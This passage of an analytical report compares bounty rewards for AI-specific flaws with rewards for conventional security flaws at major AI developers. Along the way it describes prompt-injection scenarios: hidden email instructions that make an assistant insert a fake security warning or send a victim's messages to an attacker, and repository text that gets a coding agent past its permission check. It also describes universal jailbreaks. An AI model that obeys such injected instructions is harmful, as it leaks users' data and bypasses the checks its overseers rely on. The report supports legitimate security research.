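Limiting the prize to the first success matters most when the safeguards are weak. In the example, each researcher has about a 0.7% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. Expected pay per researcher would be $173 if the company paid everyone who found one, not much more than the $125 with a single prize. If the model were easier to break, with a 95% chance that someone succeeds, expected pay would be $238 with a single prize but $738 if every success earned $25,000. A single prize therefore discourages researchers most when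 there are several jailbreaks to find, which is when the company could learn most from a second or third report.

A skilled researcher may have much better odds. The researcher who cleared all eight questions in Anthropic's first Claude Opus 4 campaign reported spending 100 hours on it. Someone who values their time at $100 an hour would risk $10,000 worth of time on a similar attempt. To break even, they would need a 40% chance of winning a $25,000 prize or a 20% chance of winning $50,000.

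Anthropic's 2024 payments averaged $519 per active participant. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, which works out to about $20 an hour, or between $13 and $29 given the uncertainty in their estimate. If Anthropic had paid only for universal jailbreaks, with no partial awards, participants would have earned only the survey fees.

Prizes in the public challenge averaged $162 per participant, or about $15 an hour, but all the money went to four entrants. Without the $25,000 that Anthropic added afterwards, the average would have been about $8 an hour. The few who succeed can earn far more. The four jailbreaks that got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to answer all eight questions took an average of 27 hours to find, by the researchers' own estimates. At the maximum prize of $25,000, that is more than $900 an hour.

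Money can't have been the only motive in the public challenge, since people had been working on it for two days before Anthropic offered any. Skilled researchers can also earn money elsewhere. The security company Gray Swan relaunched its jailbreaking contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prize money, six times OpenAI's prize, though contestants have to share it (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

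## Published rewards at Apple, Amazon, Meta, Anthropic and xAI

Apple offers up to $1 million for a flaw in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that run AI requests too demanding for a user's own device. That is 20 times OpenAI's prize for a universal jailbreak, but it rewards breaking into the servers. Apple lists no reward for manipulating the model that runs on them. Of the other four companies, only Meta appears to list separate rewards for AI-specific flaws.

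### What Private Cloud Compute promises

Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, handles simpler requests on the phone or computer and sends the rest to a PCC node, one of the servers in Apple's data centres. Requests may contain private messages, so Apple makes technical promises about how they are handled. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), an account of a flaw in the system by the security firm Sentry, summarises these promises. A node processes the request in memory and keeps none of the user's data afterwards. Before sending anything, the user's device verifies that the node runs only software Apple has recorded in a public log, a check known as attestation. Logs and performance data can leave the node only in fields Apple has approved in advance.

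Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 post that opened the bounty, invited "anyone with interest and a technical curiosity" to test these promises. Researchers can download the node software and run it in a virtual machine on a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 GB of memory. They can also read the source code of some components and alter the software to see how it behaves. Apple supplies demonstration models so the virtual node can answer requests.

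### The five PCC rewards

Apple announced the bounty with a top reward of $1 million and still listed that amount on December 4, 2026. The other four rewards had not changed either.

| Attacker's starting point | What the attacker achieves | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | Runs unsigned code on PCC with any permissions they choose | $1,000,000 |
| Remote | Obtains a user's request data, or sensitive information about the requests, outside the trust boundary | $250,000 |
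| Privileged network position | Obtains a user's request data, or other sensitive details about that person, outside the trust boundary | $150,000 |
| Privileged network position | Runs unattested code | $100,000 |
| Not specified | Finds data exposed by a mistake in deployment or configuration | $50,000 |

The trust boundary surrounds the inside of PCC, where Apple promises to protect the data. An attacker in a privileged network position already has access to part of the network that most outsiders cannot reach, so Apple pays less for attacks from that position. Unattested code is software that the attestation check should have kept off the node.

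For remote attacks, Apple pays four times as much for running code as for obtaining data, presumably because someone with full control of a node could read many users' requests. For attacks from a privileged network position, it pays more for data ($150,000) than for code ($100,000). A researcher whose unattested code also exposed a user's data could probably claim the $150,000.

Apple said in 2024 that these rewards were comparable to those for iOS, the iPhone's operating system. At the time, its top reward for attacking a device was also $1 million. Apple doubled that to $2 million in November 2025, for an attack that needs no action by the victim, but left the PCC maximum where it was. Bonuses widen the gap. Apple adds 150% for a device flaw that is new in beta software and also defeats Lockdown Mode, a setting for people at high risk of spyware:

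$2,000,000 + 150% = $5,000,000

Apple explains in its guidelines that neither bonus can apply to PCC, because the server software has no beta releases and Lockdown Mode does not cover it. A PCC report can earn more than $1 million only if Apple chooses to pay extra for exceptional research.

### How one PCC flaw earned $150,000

Sentry researcher Drinor earned $150,000 for a flaw in darwin-init, the program that prepares a PCC node for use. The program runs first when a node starts, has full control of the machine, and downloads and unpacks the packages that make up the rest of the system.

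Drinor found that darwin-init did not check the file names inside some archives. A file name can include "..", which means "go up one folder", so a malicious archive could write files well outside its intended temporary folder. The function for validating package settings could have stopped this, but it was empty in Apple's published source code. Checking the package's digital fingerprint could also have stopped it, but an attacker who supplied the settings could leave the fingerprint out. In Apple's virtual environment, Drinor used the flaw to redirect the node's telemetry, including measurements of its AI work, to an outside server.

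The payment matches the listed reward for exposing sensitive information from a privileged network position, a category that would suit an attack requiring existing control of a node's settings. The flaw is a conventional one in a system built for AI, because the attack does not depend on anything a model reads or writes. Any server that started up with the same program would have the same weakness, whatever it ran afterwards.

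### No listed reward for misleading the model

Suppose an attacker emails an iPhone user hidden instructions, and the user asks Apple Intelligence to summarize the email. The request goes to a PCC node, where the model follows the instructions and adds a false security warning with the attacker's phone number to the summary. None of the five PCC rewards applies, because PCC worked as promised: the node ran only published software, kept no data and leaked nothing through its logs. Apple's device rewards don't apply either, because those for attacks over a network require some control of the device, and this attacker controls only the text of the summary.

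A researcher could earn $1 million with the same email if it exploited a fault in the request-processing software and let the researcher run code on the node with any permissions they chose. Both attacks arrive as content for the model to read, but only this one compromises the computing environment.

An injection that steals data is harder to classify. Apple offers $250,000 for remotely obtaining a user's request data outside the trust boundary, and a hidden instruction might get an assistant to put that data into a web link. But the answer would normally return to the user's device as Apple intended and leak from there, so Apple could reasonably decide that the flaw was not in PCC. Apple might still pay, because it considers any issue with a security impact on users, even one outside its published categories, but the researcher could not predict the amount.

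Anyone may submit a report on Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC). Apple requires a reliable way to reproduce the flaw and pays only for the first complete report. It rejects AI-found flaws that nobody has properly validated, and it may stop processing reports for 180 days from a researcher who keeps sending them. In August 2026, Apple also capped the number of open reports after unvalidated AI findings overwhelmed its review queue, according to *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026).

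### Amazon's private bounty for Nova

Amazon has two bounties that cover AI. Its public programme is open to all researchers, but only those 18 or older can receive an award. The second is invitation-only and covers selected AI products, including the Nova family of models. CyberScoop's *Amazon rolls out AI bug bounty program* describes the participants as selected outside researchers and academic teams. Under the public programme's rules, Amazon may add people who regularly submit good findings to a private programme, although it may choose its Nova testers differently.

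As of December 5, 2026, neither programme appeared to have a public reward table for AI-specific flaws, and there was no confirmed maximum for Nova. The best clue to what Amazon pays is a total it gave when announcing the private programme: researchers had earned over $55,000 in the public programme for more than 30 confirmed findings in AI applications, or roughly $1,800 each. That average may include conventional flaws as well as AI-specific ones, and the private programme may pay quite different amounts.

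Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), handles vulnerability reports separately. It opened a vulnerability disclosure programme in September 2024 but offered no public bounty, according to The Stack's *AWS launches vulnerability disclosure program no public bug bounty*. Amazon sells access to Nova through AWS, so a researcher's chance of payment may depend on whether the flaw is in the model, an Amazon application or the underlying cloud service.

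### Meta's rewards for AI products

Meta's general bug bounty covers its AI assistant. In 2024, Meta gave researchers more detail on which flaws in its language models qualified (*Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024*, 2025). Qualifying flaws include attacks that extract a model's training data.

Meta's *Payout guidelines* group rewards by focus area. As of August 2026, one group almost certainly applies to AI products, because it includes a reward for "prompt smuggling".

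| What the researcher demonstrates | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Access to private user content | $130,000 |
| Access to sensitive internal Meta data | $30,000 |
| Triggering privileged or dangerous actions and changing sensitive data | $20,000 |
| Prompt smuggling | $5,000 |

Prompt smuggling presumably means slipping instructions past a model's filters or its user. If so, Meta rewards the technique itself, which Google does not. The other three rows describe results, so a hidden instruction that made Meta's assistant reveal a stranger's private messages could earn up to $130,000. That is as much as for taking over someone's Facebook account and more than twice the highest reward Microsoft advertises for an AI-specific flaw.

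Meta treats these amounts as maximums and deducts from them for any factor that limits the harm. An earlier payment suggests that the deductions can be large. In December 2024, Sandeep Hodkasia, founder of the security firm AppSecure, found that Meta AI gave each prompt and its response an identifying number, and that changing the number made Meta's servers return another user's prompt and response. Meta fixed the flaw in January 2025 and paid Hodkasia $10,000, according to TechRadar's *Bug that would expose user AI prompts and responses patched*. That is about 8% of the maximum Meta listed for private user content in 2026, though the guidelines may have been different when Meta made the payment. This was an ordinary access control flaw, so the AI group may also cover conventional flaws in AI products.

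The lowest bounty is $500, and Meta adds bonuses of up to 30%, which could raise $130,000 to $169,000.

Meta's close counterpart to PCC is WhatsApp's Private Processing, which runs AI features on users' messages inside a trusted execution environment. This is a protected part of a server meant to keep data hidden even from the company operating it. Meta's *WhatsApp Private Processing* lists up to $300,000 for running code in that environment, gaining extra privileges there or escaping to the host machine, and up to $150,000 for leaking data. If the attack works only from inside Meta, the maximum for code execution, extra privileges or a data leak drops to $50,000. As with PCC, the listed rewards are for defeating the protected environment. Access is narrower than Apple's because Meta admits researchers by invitation only.

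### Anthropic's bounty for infrastructure and code

Anthropic's main bounty covers conventional flaws in its infrastructure and code. Anthropic has closed an earlier disclosure programme and now directs all reports from it to the bounty. The policy it published on May 7, 2026 excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic asks researchers to email such problems to a separate address and offers no reward for those emails. It has paid for universal jailbreaks only through the separate programmes described earlier.

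Anthropic's May 2026 policy contains no reward table and no prices for AI-specific flaws. The only amount it lists is a discretionary $100 for a report that leads Anthropic to document a security risk or coordinate a fix by another company. There is no confirmed maximum. Anthropic distinguishes between core and non-core flaws, and presumably pays less for non-core ones. It treats flaws in a beta or research preview as non-core for the first month after release. OpenAI, by contrast, adds up to 30% to rewards for flaws in recent features.

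Some attacks on AI agents may still qualify. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user for permission before it runs certain commands, and Anthropic welcomes reports of ways to bypass this check. If hidden text in a code repository got the agent to run a command without asking, the attack would work through the model, but the flaw would be in the permission check, which is part of Anthropic's code. In May, such reports were unlikely to earn a reward because Anthropic was already working on a broader fix and expected to close many of them as duplicates. The policy also excludes cases where a user lets Claude Code edit every file in its working folder without asking and other software then runs one of those files, which Anthropic considers the user's responsibility.

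Researchers must validate each flaw, supply a working demonstration and test with an email address from HackerOne, which hosts the programme. Anthropic bars people on sanctions lists and residents of countries under US sanctions.

### xAI's rewards by severity

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, shares a HackerOne programme with the social network X. It has a public reward table, but the rows are severity levels, not classes of flaw.

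| Severity | Reward |
|---|---|
| Critical | $10,000 to $20,000 |
| High | $5,000 to $7,000 |
| Medium | $1,000 to $3,000 |
| Low | $250 to $750 |

These ranges were on xAI's website in February 2026, in a notice with an expiry date of June 7, so the company may have changed them since. In July, xAI (2026) was still advertising the same programme to researchers in a post on X. A June 2026 listing, *X (Formerly Twitter)*, included Grok's website and mobile apps among the eligible products.

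The February notice lists no rewards for AI-specific flaws. It classes prompt injection and jailbreaking as model safety issues and directs reports of them to a separate email address, with no mention of payment. X's programme policy, last revised in March 2025, also excludes "model issues". A researcher who used a hidden instruction to make Grok leak another user's data might earn nothing, whereas Google lists $15,000 for that result in its flagship products. xAI could treat the leak as a product security flaw, but its notice makes no exception for prompt injection with serious consequences.

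Any researcher may report a flaw if X can legally pay them. A panel rates impact and likelihood on five levels each and then decides the reward, much as Google's panel did under its old abuse rules.

The table below compares the main terms at the five companies.

| Company and programme | Public reward table | Highest listed reward | Separate rows for AI-specific flaws | Who may take part | Terms as of |
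|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, Private Cloud Compute | Yes | $1,000,000 | No | Anyone | December 4, 2026 |
| Amazon, Nova | No sign of one | No confirmed figure | No sign of any | Invited researchers and academic teams | December 5, 2026 |
| Meta, general bounty | Yes | $300,000 overall; $130,000 in the apparent AI group | Yes, almost certainly | Anyone Meta can legally pay; Private Processing by invitation | August 2026 |
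| Anthropic, infrastructure and code | None in its policy | No confirmed figure | No | Anyone not barred by sanctions | May 7, 2026 |
| xAI, programme shared with X | Yes, by severity | $20,000 | No | Anyone X can legally pay | February 2026 |

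## AI flaws priced against web, cloud and identity flaws

In their public bounties, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI offer much more for their best-paid conventional flaw than for any AI-specific flaw. The top conventional reward is about 4 times the top AI reward at Microsoft, 13 to 23 times at OpenAI and 50 times at Google. The gap narrows for flaws that do the same damage. The listed reward for a faulty permission check that lets an attacker steal a user's private messages is roughly 1.3 to 5 times the reward for a prompt injection that does the same. Google and Microsoft offer the same reward for a cross-site scripting flaw that steals the messages as for the prompt injection.

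Each ratio below is the conventional reward divided by the AI reward, so a ratio above 1 means the conventional flaw pays more. Budgets and severity scales differ between companies, so the comparisons start within each company.

### Google's web and cloud prices

Google's general table covers its websites and apps, which it ranks by what an attacker could reach through them. Tier 0 sites could give an attacker the user's whole account, tier 1 sites hold particularly sensitive data, and tier 2 is for ordinary Google and YouTube pages. In February 2025, Google listed these base rewards:

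| Flaw | Tier 0 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Important acquisitions | Low-priority products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote code execution | $101,010 | $101,010 | $75,000 | $10,000 | $1,337 to $5,000 |
| Unrestricted access to files or a database | $75,000 | $75,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $1,337 to $5,000 |
| Leak of sensitive personal information | $50,000 | $50,000 | $31,337 | $5,000 | $500 |
| Leak of other personal or confidential user data | $31,337 | $20,000 | $13,337 | $2,500 | $500 |
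| Cross-site scripting | $20,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 | $500 | $200 |

Google's rewards for cross-site scripting in tiers 0 to 2 are the same as those its AI matrix lists for rogue actions in flagship, standard and other products. The two sets of tiers don't group products identically, but Google evidently offers the same for its worst AI flaw as for a web flaw that affects one victim's session.

Google Cloud, which rents computing power and storage to other companies, has a separate table. Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* sends reports about Workspace, including Gmail, to the general programme. In March 2025, a breach of the cloud's production environment earned $50,000 to $101,010 in the more important products and $7,500 to $20,000 in the rest. Cross-site scripting earned the same as in the general table. For access to customers' data, the base rewards depended on whether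 the attacker already had a role in the victim's organisation or project:

| What the attacker can do | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Default | Acquired products | Low-priority products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a stranger's data | $31,337 to $50,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $13,337 | $5,000 to $7,500 |
| Read a stranger's data | $25,000 | $20,000 | $13,337 | $10,000 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 |
| Change data without permission, from an existing role | $20,000 | $13,337 | $10,000 | $7,500 | $3,133.70 |
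| Read a whole project without permission, from an existing role | $13,337 | $10,000 | $7,500 | $5,000 | $1,337 |

Payments for production breaches can fall well within the listed range. VPN Central's *Researcher Earns $148,337 for Google Cloud Production RCE Vulnerability* describes how a researcher named Shivram reported two ways to run code in the production environment. Google paid $75,000 for the second because it judged the access more serious. That payment is 3.8 times the top base reward for an AI flaw.

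Google's "Root-in-Cloud" reward, added in November 2026, is $250,000, more than any reward in the cloud table. According to Sugue (2026), in *Google Cloud raises top bug bounty to USD $250,000*, the flaw must let an attacker take over any customer's organisation or project without prior access, stolen credentials or any action by the victim. Researchers prove the flaw cryptographically against an account Google has set up for this. Google will also consider code execution in Borg, its internal production infrastructure, for this reward, but researchers who achieve it must stop immediately.

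The requirement that an attack work without any action by the victim would exclude most indirect prompt injections, since someone usually has to ask the assistant to read the hostile text. For example, an injection that took over a cloud account only after an administrator asked for a summary would have to qualify for a reward elsewhere in Google's tables.

The next table sets these prices beside Google's top AI rewards for rogue actions ($20,000) and sensitive data exfiltration ($15,000).

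| Conventional flaw | Reward | AI reward | Ratio | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root-in-Cloud | $250,000 | $20,000 | 12.5 | Base |
| Remote code execution, tier 0 or 1 | $101,010 | $20,000 | 5.1 | Base |
| Remote code execution, tier 0 or 1 | $151,515 | $30,000 | 5.1 | Ceiling |
| Leak of sensitive personal information, tier 0 or 1 | $50,000 | $15,000 | 3.3 | Base |
| Leak of other confidential data, tier 0 | $31,337 | $15,000 | 2.1 | Base |
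| Reading a stranger's cloud data, tier 1 | $25,000 | $15,000 | 1.7 | Base |
| Leak of other confidential data, tier 1 | $20,000 | $15,000 | 1.3 | Base |
| Cross-site scripting, tier 0 | $20,000 | $20,000 | 1.0 | Base |
| Leak of other confidential data, tier 2 | $13,337 | $15,000 | 0.9 | Base |

For remote code execution, the ratio of conventional to AI rewards is the same whether it compares base rewards or ceilings, because both programmes multiply by at most 1.5. Mixing the two gives either 7.6 (conventional ceiling divided by AI base reward) or 3.4 (conventional base reward divided by AI ceiling). For Root-in-Cloud, Google may have meant $250,000 as the maximum reward. If so, it should be divided by the AI ceiling, which lowers the ratio to 8.3.

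In the last row, the AI flaw pays more. In one of Google's examples, a flaw on an ordinary google.com site that leaks a user's saved address earns $13,337. An injected prompt that extracted the same address through the AI features of Google Search could earn $15,000 if the panel counted an address as sensitive.

Google's device and browser programmes have the most extreme ratios in both directions. The company's top reward is up to $1.5 million, or 50 times the AI ceiling, for an attack on the security chip in Pixel phones that needs no action by the victim (Help Net Security, *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M*). A full chain of Chrome flaws can earn $250,000, or 8.3 times the AI ceiling, and SecurityWeek reports an equal bonus for bypassing MiraclePtr, one of the browser's defences against memory errors.

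Gangwar (2026), in *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*, puts the base reward for memory corruption in Chrome at $2,000 after the October increase, a tenth of the base reward for a rogue action in Google's AI matrix. Before the increase it was $500, or a fortieth of the AI reward, which did not change. The two rewards also cover different things, because a memory flaw may be only one step in an attack, whereas the AI matrix pays for an attack that already harms someone.

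### Microsoft's cloud, identity and Windows prices

Microsoft's overview page, *Bounty Programs*, listed one maximum reward for each programme in February 2026. The table compares some of these with the Copilot programme's overall maximum of $30,000 and its $8,000 maximum for an AI-specific flaw.

| Programme | Maximum | Ratio to Copilot's $30,000 | Ratio to its AI-specific $8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
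| Hyper-V | $250,000 | 8.3 | 31.3 |
| Identity | $100,000 | 3.3 | 12.5 |
| Windows Insider Preview | $100,000 | 3.3 | 12.5 |
| Azure | $60,000 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| Edge | $30,000 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Xbox | $20,000 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| M365 | $19,500 | 0.7 | 2.4 |

Hyper-V runs several virtual computers on one machine and isolates them from each other. The identity programme covers the systems that log people in to Microsoft accounts and company networks. Azure is Microsoft's cloud platform, and Windows Insider Preview is the test version of Windows. M365 covers online office services such as Office 365.

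All these figures are listed maximums. Microsoft's overview does not separate base rewards from ceilings, but for Copilot the two are normally the same.

The first ratio column, based on Microsoft's overview, understates the gap for AI-specific flaws because Copilot's $30,000 reward is for code injection and deserialization, which are conventional flaws. The reward ratio between login flaws in Microsoft's identity services and prompt injections in Copilot is 12.5, not 3.3.

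The overview also seems to have been out of date in places. It listed a maximum of $15,000 for .NET, Microsoft's software development platform, although SecurityWeek had already reported an increase to $40,000. It listed $20,000 for Dynamics 365 and Power Platform, but a month later that programme was offering $30,000 for a critical AI flaw. The amounts for Azure and identity may also be out of date. The Copilot amount was current, since Microsoft still listed $30,000 after revising that programme's page in October.

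Dynamics changes the comparison more than any of these corrections. It pays $30,000 for a critical AI-specific flaw. Identity pays 3.3 times that and Hyper-V 8.3 times, the same ratios as in the first ratio column. If the AI flaw also crosses from one customer's tenant to another, the Dynamics reward doubles to $60,000. On the February maximums, identity then pays 1.7 times as much as Dynamics, Hyper-V pays 4.2 times as much, and Azure pays the same.

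### OpenAI's two maximums

OpenAI's security bounty pays a base reward of up to $100,000, which is 13.3 times the $7,500 maximum for its safety bounty. With every bonus included, the security maximum rises to about $172,000, or 22.9 times the safety maximum. This assumes that safety reports earn no bonuses, since OpenAI hasn't announced any.

The higher ratio probably applies only some of the time. *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr* (Schock, 2026) lists the bonuses included in the $172,000 as quality, loyalty and campaign, which suggests that OpenAI pays the extra 30% for a recent feature only during campaigns. At other times, a researcher could earn at most $132,250, which is 17.6 times the safety maximum.

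These figures all concern exceptional flaws. An ordinary critical flaw in ChatGPT has a top base reward of $30,000, four times the safety maximum. That gap is new. If OpenAI's 2023 ranges still applied when it opened the safety bounty to the public in March 2026, an ordinary critical security flaw earned at most $6,500, or 0.9 times the new safety maximum. For about seven months, the best AI-specific report may have earned slightly more than an ordinary critical one.

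OpenAI's private $50,000 prize for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards is closer to the security rewards. It is half the top base reward for a conventional flaw and more than the top base reward for an ordinary critical one.

### One hostile email, priced at each company

Suppose an attacker sends someone an email with hidden instructions. When the victim asks an AI assistant to summarise their inbox, the assistant follows the instructions and sends the victim's private messages to the attacker. A researcher demonstrates the attack on their own test accounts, and it works most of the time. Nobody has reported it before.

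This is almost exactly the email-summary example that OODA Loop repeated from Google's list, so it belongs in the sensitive data exfiltration row. Gmail is a flagship product, so the base reward is $15,000. An excellent and novel report could earn $22,500, while a poor one would earn $7,500 if the AI programme halves rewards for low quality, as the general programme did in February 2025. The main risk is that the panel decides the messages aren't sensitive, because the most plausible alternative category, access control bypass, pays less than $5,000.

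Microsoft's award depends first on which assistant reads the email. Consumer Copilot could read it if the victim had their webmail open in the Edge browser. Microsoft might count the victim's request for a summary as a user action, which would make the attack "important" under its severity guide. A complete report under inference manipulation would then earn $4,000, or $8,000 if Microsoft considered the attack "critical". Possible awards range from $400, for an incomplete report of an important flaw, to $12,000, for a complete report that Microsoft accepts as critical information disclosure.

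The temporary reward table for Microsoft 365 Copilot in Outlook, the more natural target, expired in March 2026. An AI feature in Dynamics 365 that reads customers' emails would fall under the business software table. A complete report of the same attack on that feature would earn $20,000 if the flaw were rated important and $30,000 if it were rated critical, and the tenant bonus could raise the reward to $60,000.

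At OpenAI, the attack belongs in the safety bounty, which pays $250 to $7,500. If OpenAI's staff moved the report to the security bounty, it could earn up to $30,000 as an ordinary critical flaw.

| Assistant | Row and main assumption | Listed reward | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's assistant in Gmail | Sensitive data exfiltration, flagship; messages count as sensitive | $15,000 | $7,500 to $22,500 |
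| Microsoft Copilot in Edge | Inference manipulation; asking for a summary counts as an action | $4,000 | $400 to $12,000 |
| Microsoft AI feature in Dynamics 365 | Inference manipulation; same assumption, complete report | $20,000 | $20,000 to $60,000 |
| OpenAI agent connected to email | Third-party prompt injection; works at least half the time | Not fixed | $250 to $7,500 |

The biggest difference in the listed rewards is between two Microsoft products, where one reward is five times the other. Google's reward is 3.75 times Microsoft's reward for consumer Copilot if Microsoft counts the request for a summary as an action by the victim, and 1.9 times if it doesn't.

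The other vendors' rules provide less detail. The same attack could earn up to $130,000 at Meta, before deductions, but may earn nothing at xAI. Apple, Anthropic and Amazon list no reward that clearly covers it.

### The same messages, stolen without the model

Now suppose the assistant is not involved. The attacker changes a record number in a web address, and a faulty permission check lets them open a stranger's messages.

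Google would treat this flaw in Gmail as a leak under its general programme. One of Google's worked examples puts its Chat service in tier 1, and Gmail probably belongs there too. The base reward is $20,000 if the messages count as confidential user data and $50,000 if they count as sensitive personal information. With the February 2025 quality multipliers, the possible rewards range from $10,000 to $75,000. In Copilot, the flaw would count as improper access control, and awards would range from $1,000 for an incomplete report of an important flaw to $20,000 for a complete report of a critical one. OpenAI would handle it under its security bounty, which pays up to $30,000 for an ordinary critical flaw in ChatGPT, up to $100,000 for an exceptional one, and about $172,000 with every bonus.

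| Company | Permission flaw | Prompt injection | Ratio | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $20,000 | $15,000 | 1.3 | Base |
| Microsoft, Copilot | $20,000 | $8,000 | 2.5 | Listed reward, both critical |
| OpenAI | $30,000 | $7,500 | 4.0 | Highest base reward, ordinary critical flaw |

Each ratio depends on one classification. Google's rises to 3.3 if private messages are classed as sensitive personal information. Microsoft's falls to 1.7 if the injection is classed as information disclosure, and rises to 5 if the injection is rated only "important" because the victim has to request a summary. OpenAI's rises to 13.3 if the permission flaw is classed as exceptional.

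A permission flaw can also let an attacker expose every user's records by trying one record number after another, without anyone opening an email. A cross-site scripting flaw is a closer match for the injection. In that case, the hostile email contains a script instead of instructions, and when the victim opens it, the script runs and sends their other messages to the attacker. Google's base reward for this flaw in a tier 1 product is $15,000, the same as for the injection. In Copilot, cross-site scripting and inference manipulation earn the same reward at each severity, from $1,000 to $8,000 for a complete report. OpenAI has not published a reward for cross-site scripting, so the same comparison can't be made for its program.

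### What can move a ratio

Severity thresholds differ even where two companies use the same word. A single click by the victim can halve Microsoft's reward for a prompt injection, but Google's general rules lower a reward only for "significant user interaction", so the same click might not reduce the reward there. A prompt injection that works on a third of attempts, with no action by the victim, could be critical at Microsoft but ineligible at OpenAI under its 50% rule.

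Rewards can also vary widely below a programme's maximum. In the Copilot table, only two of the 14 rows reach $30,000 for a critical flaw, and the median row is worth $10,000. Microsoft's $100,000 for identity covers several login systems and many ways to attack them, so an ordinary identity flaw may earn much less. OpenAI's $7,500 covers both stealing a victim's email and evading a ban. Rewards can vary widely even within one class of flaw. Among the worked examples in Google's general table, a cross-site scripting flaw that affects every page translated into English earns $20,000, while one on an acquired company's site that takes a million web requests to exploit earns $300.

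Vendors can also depart from their tables. In February 2025, Google's panel could add a standard $1,000 at its discretion, and the general programme sometimes ran temporary 75% bonuses. Such a bonus would raise the reward for a tier 1 cross-site scripting flaw from the listed $15,000 to $26,250, while the equivalent prompt injection would still earn $15,000.

Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, updated on November 20, 2026, leave every amount to the company's sole discretion, so two identical reports could earn different amounts. A report without a working exploit may earn part of a bounty, and Microsoft may add more if the researcher supplies the exploit within 90 days. A researcher who disagrees with the severity or the amount can ask for one new review within 30 days, after which the decision is final. The Copilot rules also allow awards above the amounts in the reward table.

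ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* reports that after Microsoft widened its bounties, it received more than 300 additional reports and awarded more than $800,000 for flaws that would not have qualified before. That averages roughly $2,700 per additional report, about a third of what the Copilot table lists for a critical prompt injection.

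## How much has been paid for AI flaws

Google paid roughly $890,000 for AI flaws in 2025, about 5% of the $17.1 million it paid in bounties that year. No other major developer appears to publish a comparable yearly figure. Microsoft paid more than $20 million in bounties in the year to June 2026 but did not say how much went to Copilot or any other AI product. OpenAI releases only counts and averages. In early 2026, its security bounty paid an average of about $590 per flaw.

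### Google from 2023 to October 2025

In the first year of Google's AI bounties, researchers sent in about 150 reports and earned $55,000, according to MediaPost's *Google Paid $11.8M In Bug Bounties In 2024*. One report in six led to an important improvement. Across all its programmes, Google paid 660 people $11.8 million in 2024, so AI flaws earned around 0.5% of the total. (The match is rough, because the AI bounty's first year began in late October 2023.)

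The $55,000 averages $367 per report, including those that earned nothing. Averages elsewhere at Google were higher, but they cover only valid reports. For 2024, Google (2025) reported 337 valid flaws in Chrome and $3.4 million in rewards for the browser, or about $10,000 per flaw. The Abuse programme, which then handled AI flaws, paid over $290,000 for more than 250 valid reports, or about $1,160 each.

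By October 6, 2025, the running total for AI flaws had passed $430,000. Google's bounties came to $10 million in 2023, $11.8 million in 2024 and $17.1 million in 2025. If it paid them evenly through each year, it spent about $26.7 million between the launch of the AI bounty and that date. The share for AI flaws is then:

$430,000 ÷ $26.7 million = 1.6%

Google probably paid most of the $430,000 at an invitation-only AI hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025, where researchers filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000. With the $55,000 from the first year, that makes over $455,000, slightly more than the $430,000 total Google announced six months later. That total may have been out of date or left out some of the event's rewards.

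### Google's 2025 total

The amounts below come from SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*. The last row is the total minus the other rows, and presumably consists mostly of rewards for Google's websites and apps.

| Google programme | Paid in 2025 | Share of $17.1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | $3.7 million | 22% |
| Cloud | $3.5 million | 20% |
| Android and devices | $2.9 million | 17% |
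| AI | $890,000 | 5% |
| Abuse, excluding AI | $482,000 | 3% |
| Open source | $327,000 | 2% |
| Everything else | $5.3 million | 31% |

News outlets disagree about whether the $890,000 covers only 2025. Heise's *Google*, a report on the company's annual figures, gives it as the total for 2025, of which the new AI programme paid $390,000. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* treats it as a running total and puts the new programme's share at $350,000. If the $890,000 includes earlier years, subtracting the first year's $55,000 leaves at most $835,000 for 2025, which lowers the AI share of Google's bounties only slightly, from 5.2% to 4.9%.

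The true share may be somewhat higher, because other Google programmes pay for flaws in AI features. Researchers earned Android rewards in 2025 for logic errors in how Gemini runs on phones, including one that let them get past the lock screen. Google doesn't appear to count such rewards in its AI total.

Payments rose quickly after Google opened its separate AI programme in October 2025. In less than three months, the programme paid either $350,000 or $390,000, nearly as much as Google had reported for the previous two years. Even the higher amount would cover only 26 reports at $15,000, the base reward for a flaw that lets an attacker steal sensitive data from a flagship product. Some of the money may have been for flaws reported at a live event in Mexico City that October, which included AI among its targets.

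Google gives results for four live events in 2025. The means below are calculated from those results.

| Event | Main targets | Reports | Rewards | Mean per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, April | AI | Over 70 | Over $400,000 | About $5,700 |
| Sunnyvale, June | Cloud | 130 | $1,600,000 | $12,300 |
| Las Vegas, August | Not specified | 77 | $380,000 | $4,900 |
| Mexico City, October | AI, Android, cloud and others | 107 | $566,000 | $5,300 |

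The average report at the cloud event earned about twice as much as the average report at the AI event. Google paid $2.9 million across the four events, or 17% of its bounties for the year. If Google includes event rewards in its programme totals, the Tokyo event accounts for about 45% of the year's AI payments, and the Sunnyvale event accounts for a similar share of the cloud payments.

Google does not appear to have published a total for AI bug bounty payments for 2026. In May, ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) reported that the company expected its overall bounty payments to keep rising that year.

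### Microsoft's $17 million and $20 million

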